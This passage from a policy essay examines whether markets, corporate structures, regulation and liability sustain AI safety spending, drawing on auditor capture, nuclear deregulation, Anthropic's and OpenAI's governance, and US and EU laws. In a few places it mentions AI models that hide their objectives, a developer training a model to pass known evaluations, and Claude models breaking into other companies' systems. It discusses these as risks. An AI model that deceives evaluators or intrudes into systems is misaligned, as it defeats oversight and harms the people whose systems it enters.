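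### Evaluators chosen and paid by those they test

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment combined these changes, so it can't show which mattered most.

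An AI developer that chooses its outside testers has similar power over them. A tester who reports an inconvenient danger may not get the next contract. Refusing payment only partly solves this, because testers still depend on the developer for early access to its models. If a developer can choose between a group that wants six weeks and one that will finish in six days, the slower group has a reason to hurry even if nobody asks it to.

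Only a few organisations can test frontier models, but the Chilean results suggest that two testers may be enough to cause the problem. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area a single tester, chosen by public tender, or assigning drivers to testers and charging those who want to switch. This works for cars because testing is mandatory. If AI testing is voluntary, a strict evaluator may get no clients even if it has no competitors.

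Manipulated AI tests would also be harder to detect. In Gujarat, researchers could see many results bunched just below the limit, which accurate measurements would not produce. Only a few frontier models come out each year, so there are too few results to show such a pattern. Having a different team repeat a sample of the tests would work better, as long as it had the same access to the model.

Independent testing would not help if a product behaves well only during tests. Volkswagen installed devices in its cars that detected laboratory tests and changed how the engine ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that used measurements taken outside the laboratory and linked stronger competition among carmakers to more cheating. An AI developer could get a similar result without such a device by training a model on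 tasks that closely resemble the evaluator's. Evaluators therefore need some tests that developers have never seen.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Around 2000, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete in wholesale electricity markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors before and after their sale with reactors that remained under price regulation, and found that safety had improved, although critics had expected it to get worse. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity.

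Hausman attributes this to the cost of an outage. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner earns a large profit on each day of operation and loses it when a fault or a regulator stops the plant. If a reactor earns $700,000 a day after running costs, a 20-day shutdown would cost its owner $14 million. Maintenance that costs $1 million and reduces the chance of such a shutdown by 10 percentage points would save $1.4 million on average, so it pays for itself. Utilities under price regulation could pass many of their costs on to customers, which gave them less reason to avoid outages.

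The improvement is doubtful. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected several problems in the data on unplanned shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were left out. However, neither study found that competition made reactors less safe. Rose found no rise in airline accidents after the United States deregulated the industry in 1978. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* describes a review of US aviation, US railways and British nuclear power that found no widespread safety lapses after deregulation.

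Meltdowns are too rare for the data to measure their risk, so Hausman assumes that plants with fewer minor faults are also less likely to have a disaster. She adds that the result depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that it may not hold for a plant about to close permanently, because its owner has little future profit to protect.

### When do money and safety move together?

A simple calculation can reconcile most of these findings. Suppose a safety measure prevents n accidents a year on average. People trace each accident to the firm with probability t, and the firm then loses L, which cannot be more than it owns. The measure costs c in money and k hours of production, each worth p. Its benefits arrive a year later, and r is the return the firm needs on money it spends now. The measure is profitable if

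n × t × L > (1 + r) × (c + p × k)

A firm short of cash has a high r, which fits the results for airlines and workplaces. A mine has a high p when its metal becomes more valuable. For a reactor, a high price also raises L, because a fault can stop production for weeks, whereas a mine can often keep working after an injury. A garage that wrongly passes a car has a very low t, because nobody can trace a city's smog to one test.

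Two hypothetical dangers each cause an average of 10 units of harm a year. The first is an everyday fault that causes 10 accidents a year, each with 1 unit of harm. People trace 90 percent of these accidents to the firm, which bears 0.8 units of the harm from each one traced. The second is a disaster that happens once in 100 years and causes 1,000 units of harm. The firm's assets are worth only 100 units, and the chance that anyone can prove it was responsible is 50 percent. For either danger, a measure that requires 1 unit of spending and 1 unit of lost production would halve the number of accidents.

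| Danger and state of the firm | What the firm saves | What the measure costs it | Is it profitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday fault, healthy finances (r = 10%) | 3.6 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Everyday fault, short of cash (r = 100%) | 3.6 | 4.0 | No |
| Everyday fault, production worth three times as much (r = 10%) | 3.6 | 4.4 | No |
| Rare disaster, healthy finances (r = 10%) | 0.25 | 2.2 | No |

The measure prevents 5 units of harm a year in every row. Better finances make it worthwhile to prevent the everyday fault, but even interest-free credit would not make it profitable to prevent the disaster. Frequency also affects what a firm can learn. After two years without the measure, the firm has seen about 20 everyday accidents and can tell whether a repair helps, but it may never see the disaster.

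### Which AI harms meet these conditions?

Ordinary AI failures resemble reactor outages, while the most serious dangers have more in common with a dirty exhaust.

| Harm | How often does it happen? | Can people trace it to the firm? | What does the firm lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdown | Often enough to count | Yes | Days or weeks of sales |
| Polluting car that wrongly passes its test | Daily | Hardly ever | Little, unless an inspector catches it |
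| A hosted AI model stops working or makes obvious errors | Often | Yes | Sales and customers |
| A criminal uses an AI model to plan an attack | Unknown | Often not | Little, unless a court holds it liable |
| A developer loses control of a very capable model | No large-scale case so far | Perhaps too late to matter | At most, everything it owns |

For the failures in the third row, a profitable AI company will probably also be more reliable. Profits make safeguards against attacks and loss of control affordable, but give the company little reason to buy them.

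Smaller incidents could partly make up for this, as minor faults do at reactors. When AI models broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, the victims were easy to identify and the developers lost weeks of training time. Preventing such incidents also makes a catastrophe less likely if the two have the same causes, but they may not. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel led by James Baker found that the company had taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe in other ways. An AI model that hides its objectives could likewise cause few visible incidents until it is capable enough to do serious damage.

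AI companies also have less time to earn back what they spend on safety. A reactor can run for decades, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-5 as its leading model within months. A developer about to replace a model has less reason to fix it, just as the owner of a plant about to close has less reason to repair the plant. However, a bad accident would still hurt sales of the developer's next model.

The studies of debt are most relevant to start-ups and to small firms that build products on other companies' models. The largest developers had plenty of cash in 2026 but not enough computing power. Anthropic, for example, bought expensive capacity at short notice despite its large reserves. The mines are a better comparison for a company in that position. Suppose monitoring uses 20 hours of chip time, which rents for $40 at $2 an hour. If the company cannot get more chips, and customers would pay $5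 for each of those hours, monitoring costs it $100 in lost sales.

Such a company may therefore be under more pressure to skimp on safety in a boom than in a mild downturn. Anthropic's training tasks outpaced its checks in the spring of 2026, around the time its quarterly revenue more than doubled. This fits the pattern but is only one case. In a downturn, spare chips would make monitoring cheaper for a developer with large reserves, but a start-up with three months of cash might have to switch it off.

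## Can a company's legal structure protect its safety spending from investors?

Preventing a rare disaster often costs a company more than it saves, so a company that does it anyway is spending its owners' money on other people's safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen legal structures that allow this by letting directors accept lower profits and giving some power over the board to people or bodies whose job is to protect a mission.

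### What a public benefit corporation must do

Directors of an ordinary US company already have a lot of freedom to spend on safety, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions and safety may pay off in the long run. But directors risk losing in court if they admit that it won't. In 2010, a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at the classified-ads site Craigslist, whose founders wanted to preserve its culture of public service. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company cannot openly pursue a mission at the expense of shareholder value.

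A public benefit corporation can protect safety spending from investors because its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. A board could probably defend delaying a model for six months at a cost of billions of dollars, but it could probably also defend releasing the model immediately if it had studied the risk and thought it acceptable.

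Only shareholders can sue over this balance. Someone harmed by the company's AI can claim damages but cannot ask a court to make the directors give the public more weight. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2 percent of the company. If it is listed on a stock exchange, they can instead qualify with $2 million in shares, if that is less. At the price of Anthropic's public offering, 2 percent was worth more than $25 billion, so listing lowered the threshold to $2 million and allowed far more investors to sue, including campaign groups. Shareholders who sue would still have to show that no sensible director could have made the decision.

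The law also requires the company to report at least every two years on how it has served its purpose and the people it affects, but does not require it to publish its safety budget. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic's disclosures for describing effort rather than results, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to outsiders.

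The main weakness of this legal form is that it permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic acknowledges this in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* and set up a trust to provide some of that accountability.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, although one of the four seats requires an additional approval. The trust's power comes from one of five classes of shares.

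| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Any claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| A | The public, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
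| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Public investors therefore have very little say, though they gain some if the founders disagree or leave their joint company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share lapses once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect three directors, and the trust would still elect four.

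The trust also has weaknesses. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that it is a "purpose trust", whose trustees serve a goal rather than a named group of beneficiaries. Members of the public therefore can't sue as beneficiaries if the trustees neglect that goal. According to the essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Anthropic itself and groups of long-standing shareholders are among those who can enforce the trust agreement. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

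That essay predates the public offering. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had carried a report that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust depends on the employees' support to keep the founders from overruling it.

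A vacancy can also leave the trust without a board majority. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found the seat still vacant on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie. The trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted the rest of the board that summer, when Claude models broke into other companies' systems.

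### Delaying a model by six months

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn $6 billion in profit over the next six months. Some tests suggest that it hides its objectives, but the evidence is unclear. The chief executive wants to release it now, but several directors want six more months of testing.

| Who | Could they insist on the delay? | Could they stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes, unless the board objects | Only if the board allows it |
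| The trust's four directors | Yes, if all four agree | Yes, if all four agree |
| The other three directors | Only with a fourth vote | Only with a fourth vote |
| The trust | Only by replacing directors | Only by replacing directors |
| The founders, as shareholders | No | Perhaps, if employees help them overrule the trust |
| Public shareholders | No | No, though they can sell their shares or sue |
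| Amazon, Google and other partners | No | Not by voting |
| People the model might harm | No | No |

If all four of the trust's directors favour the delay, they win by four votes to three. But the board has to hear about the problem first. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus leaving such decisions to the board. Managers could treat the release as routine and never ask for a vote.

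If one of the four directors sides with the chief executive, the release goes ahead. The trustees could replace that director, but perhaps not before customers had the model. The replacement would also have to use independent judgement and might vote the same way. The trustees cannot order the delay themselves, because the S-1 denies them authority over daily management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

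Shareholders who sued over the lost $6 billion would probably fail, because the directors could point to the company's public purpose. The structure therefore protects a delay that the board already wants. Whether the board wants one depends on who sits on it. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its members in October 2026 were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

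The closest thing to a test came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause training. Under the old policy, the board had to consult the trust before approving changes. The trust did not prevent this one, perhaps because the trustees found the company's reasons convincing. Anthropic has said that it designed the trust for decisions with consequences far beyond the company, and withdrawing a promise to stop building dangerous models seems to be one.

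An older case shows how owners can bypass an independent board. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a separate board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Seven US states responded by selling pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that the arrangement was "ill-considered", because the board could do great damage to Unilever and was hard to remove. But in 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections, and sales continued. An AI company could similarly try to sell or license a model that its guardians wanted to hold back. Anthropic's charter makes this harder to do quietly, because the company must notify the trust before transferring a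 sufficiently capable model.

### OpenAI's changes of structure

In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at a generous 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. The cap reduced the reward for extreme success, but until investors reached it, they lost money from a delay like any other shareholder.

The non-profit's board could also dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

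The employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many also supported Altman or feared for the company, so it is unclear how much the money mattered. Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal, whereas an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. Either way, the board had clear legal authority to dismiss him, but its decision lasted less than a week.

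In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and dropped the caps on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a 26 percent stake and kept the power to appoint and remove every director. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that on safety and security questions the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily have to balance the two.

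If OpenAI faced the same six-month decision, an internal group would assess the model and advise Altman or a delegate, who would make the initial decision. The committee could then insist on the delay. Outside shareholders could not stop it, but the Foundation could replace the company's directors, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could act if OpenAI broke its commitments to them.

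It is less clear how independent the committee would be, because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI's training pause in August didn't test the committee's power, because the managers were willing to stop.

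### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have no comparable trust or foundation, but their founders are well protected from other shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15 percent of its shares, and Google's founders hold about half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes those shares as part of the same trend.

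They also have advertising profits. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024, so a delay that cost it $6 billion would use up about three weeks of that profit. Meta's virtual reality division lost more than $17 billion in the same year, and Zuckerberg kept funding it despite years of complaints from investors. A founder with that much control could spend as much on AI safety. But no one at either company has a specific legal duty to insist on it, and a founder who lost interest could cut the budget just as easily.

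Even very profitable companies can still need investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Share prices can also influence a founder whom nobody can outvote. In November 2022, after Meta had lost most of its market value in a year, Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 employees.

### Staff shares, lenders and computing contracts

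Anthropic's founders have a similar reason to care about the share price. Each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80 percent, but a 10 percent fall would still cost each of them $400 million on the remaining $4 billion. It would also shrink their planned donations, which a generous founder may care about more. The same fall would cost an engineer with $3 million in shares $300,000, and many employees would have similar sums at stake if the founders asked them to help overrule the trust.

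Suppliers have influence over Anthropic through their contracts. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google owned 13.4 percent, both without ordinary votes. The chip company Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to finance some of the rent and has bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, but reports no case of a supplier using these rights to pressure the company.

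Some of this financing rewards fast expansion. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. AMD paid half of that at the public offering, and the rest depends on further progress. If a safety pause slowed the installation of new chips, some of the money would arrive later.

Anthropic must also keep paying for computing during a delay. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026, or $194 million a day. The company could afford the delay for now, since $6 billion is about 5 percent of the $117 billion it kept from its share sales. With much smaller reserves, it might have to ask suppliers for more time, and they could demand a quicker release in return. The charter would still allow the directors to refuse, but the company might then be unable to pay its computing bills.

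These structures give a board more legal freedom to put safety first than an ordinary board would have, but the company faces the same bills, and none of the charters reserves any money for safety. Anthropic has set aside a large sum for another public purpose, putting about 5 percent of the company, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund that will give money away. A similar fund for safety research would be harder for managers to cut than a yearly budget. But if it held only Anthropic shares, it would lose value in the same downturn that made the company want to save money.

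## Can regulation, liability and insurance sustain safety spending?

A company's charter binds only that company, so directors who pay for extra safety work may still lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A law can impose the same cost, such as that of a mandatory test, on every developer. No developer is then at a disadvantage for paying it, and each can pass part of it on to customers without being undercut.

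A law requiring safety testing works only if breaking it is unprofitable. Suppose two developers can either release a new model now or test it for three more months. Each earns 50 if both test, but only 40 if both release now, because accidents put off customers. If only one tests, it earns 20 and its rival earns 70. Without a law, releasing now earns a developer 20 more whatever its rival does. If a regulator catches half of all violations, any fine above 40 makes testing the better choice. Both developers then earn 50 instead of 40, so they may welcome a rule that neither would have followed alone. A law also means they don't need a private agreement to test, which could break antitrust rules.

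### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A badly placed rule can reduce safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a provider and a downstream firm that adapts its AI model for a use such as medical screening. The provider brings the model's safety to a level β₀, and the downstream firm then raises it to β₁. They share revenue, which in the simplest version depends only on the final level of safety. Their profits are

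provider: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

downstream firm: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the provider's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each company. Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split revenue equally. Without a law, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.50. A new law then requires finished products to reach 0.49 but sets no requirement for the provider. Although the product already exceeds this minimum, the provider stops investing in safety, because the downstream firm must now reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market.

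| Rule | Provider's safety work | Final safety | Provider's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and product must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, a standard between 0.375 and 0.50 that binds only the downstream company lowers safety to the legal minimum. A standard below 0.375 has no effect, and one above 0.50 makes the product safer unless it is so strict that the companies abandon the product. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard will reduce safety under any revenue split that gives both companies a share.

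The result comes from assuming that, without a law, the downstream firm adds the same 0.25 whatever the provider has done. If the provider does less, the product becomes less safe and both firms lose revenue. A standard spares the provider that loss by forcing the downstream firm to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, described earlier, downstream firms make up the shortfall even without a standard, so a weak standard gives the provider no new way to avoid costs.

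The problem also disappears if the law binds both companies. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. They could not achieve this by promising each other to do the safety work, because once the provider had reached 0.5, the downstream firm would do better to stop at 0.75, leaving the provider with a profit of only 0.125. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this is one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

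The main laws on frontier AI avoid this problem because they apply to model developers. The risk is greater with rules that make a hospital or bank responsible for an AI product but place no obligations on the company that trained the underlying model.

### The European, Californian and New York laws

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws regulating developers of the most capable models, though New York's does not take effect until January 2027.

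| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same group |
| Work that costs money | Tests, including simulated attacks; reducing serious risks; security; incident reports; documentation | A public safety framework; a report on each new model; incident reports; a channel for whistleblowers | A public safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
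| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities or its reach, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers of smaller models mainly have to document them, respect copyright and summarise their training data, and the Act exempts free open-source models from much of the documentation. It also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover some of the most dangerous experiments. In California, smaller developers of frontier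 models must publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents, but they don't need a safety framework.

The EU requires developers to reduce serious risks, while California mostly requires them to disclose how they address them. A Californian developer writes its own framework and must follow it, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore would not stop a company from withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it does make it illegal to ignore a promise that is still in the framework.

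The European and Californian penalties also differ greatly. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict them or withdraw them from the European market, and fine their developers. A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion for a company earning at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. California's maximum fine for a single violation equals eight minutes of revenue at that rate. A company that broke the Californian law would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

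### What compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants. Checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5 and 9 percent of the system's value. These figures are a poor guide to the costs for frontier models, which are far more expensive both to test and to build.

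Much of the cost of testing doesn't depend on the developer's size. If tests and audits cost $50 million a year, they would equal about 0.3 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, but half the budget of a laboratory that spends $100 million. Delay could cost a large developer much more than testing. The hypothetical model in the previous section would have earned $6 billion in six months, so a compulsory three-month delay would cost about $3 billion in profit.

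Kierans and colleagues argue that careful records can also save money. They cite nuclear industry research, based partly on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that operators with well-documented safety management faced less liability and could get insurance and loans more easily. AI developers could expect the same benefit only if courts and insurers learn to distinguish records that show serious safety work from records that are merely long.

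### The US federal bills

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which covered AI safety, education, research and cybersecurity. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the bill would have banned states from regulating AI model development for three years, and industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the ban could override all three existing state laws on frontier developers, including one in Illinois.

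Many safety advocates liked the draft's federal rules but not its preemption of state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance because of its effect on state law. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling (quoted in Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

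On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developers, where each tier has all the duties of the one below it.

| Developer | Who is included | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
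| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time |

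The bill comes closer to a safety standard than California's law does. The verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the verifier found a disaster was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewals would require new findings.

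The fines look small compared with the profits of a successful model. A developer that broke an emergency order would owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, and the limit for most other breaches is $1 million a day. The hypothetical model above would earn about $33 million a day. The threat of prosecution for wilful violations would probably deter managers more than the fines.

Another weakness is that the bill would let officials raise its thresholds by regulation, but its summary lists no power to lower them. As training methods improve, a developer can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Only Congress could then bring it back under the law.

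### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill and shared it with some congressional offices. Politico published the text on 16 October. Under the bill, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

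| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a dangerous model | The Secretary of Commerce, with a hearing and court review | A federal court, after Commerce proves its case |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register with Commerce, but need no licence |
| Rules for evaluators | Officials can write and update them | Officials cannot set any |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overrides the same kinds of rules and stops states from suspending a model |

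Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company's business interests won out over its safety concerns in the draft. He quotes Bullock's prediction that auditors without licences would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The evidence on vehicle inspectors described earlier supports that prediction, since testers in Chile became more lenient as soon as they had a competitor. Hashim also reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, that the draft tells the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but not the harm that the public might suffer if the model stayed in use.

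Hashim considers the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's on security, models that escape their test environments, and AI that automates AI research. Involving a judge can also be argued for, because an official who can halt a dangerous model can also threaten to halt the model of a company that has displeased the president, as Anthropic did in the Pentagon dispute. But a model that helps people attack computer networks could do a lot of damage during a court case. The FRONTIER Act's short provisional orders, followed by a hearing at which the government has to justify them, seem a better compromise than making officials win a court case first.

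Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put ideas the company had already published into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that companies circulate a bill to show what they are asking for. Cimino also promised to rewrite the section on state laws. On 7 December, chief executive Dario Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

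Congress was slow to act on these proposals. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. Some states went further on audits. California passed a law to create a register of AI auditors by 2029, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

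### Do the rules protect safety or incumbents?

Large companies can gain from regulation that hurts smaller rivals more than it hurts them. A yearly audit that OpenAI could easily afford could keep a start-up out of the market, and an established developer might support the audit for that reason while arguing for it on safety grounds.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to answer this objection with the tiers. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill covers only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years can afford an auditor. But the exemptions leave out small developers, which can also build or release something dangerous, especially if they start from a large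 company's published model.

The limits on state laws are a clearer benefit to established developers. Companies would follow one set of rules instead of many, which would save them money without making anyone less safe. But states could not adopt stricter rules later, and a large developer with lobbyists in Washington may find it easier to block stricter rules in one legislature than in fifty.

Large developers do not all want the same rules, though. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the Massachusetts proposal put Anthropic at odds with other big technology companies. A developer that already pays for outside evaluations would lose little if its rivals had to pay for them too. Such a rule would both protect its position and raise the industry's standard, so the developer's motives are a poor guide to whether the rule is good.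 A better test is whether the rule makes the largest companies do something they would otherwise skip. A law that only requires them to publish the frameworks they already have would mainly stop them from going back to publishing nothing.

### Liability

Regulators have to decide in advance which precautions to require, while liability leaves that choice to developers and makes them pay for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, developers pay even if they were not careless, so they have a financial reason to adopt any safeguard that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

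Under negligence law, which covers many accidents in the United States, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues point out that a company can fall short of reasonable care even when it follows its industry's usual practice. In a 1932 case, a court held the owners of a tugboat without a working radio receiver liable for lost cargo, even though most tugboats lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. An AI developer therefore could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals had skipped the same test. Kierans and colleagues add that courts could use voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

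Liability works less well when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year, but the owners can lose only the $100 billion, so their expected cost is at most $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk would save society $500 million a year but save the owners at most $50 million, so they have no financial reason to buy it. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof" because it could not pay what a court ordered.

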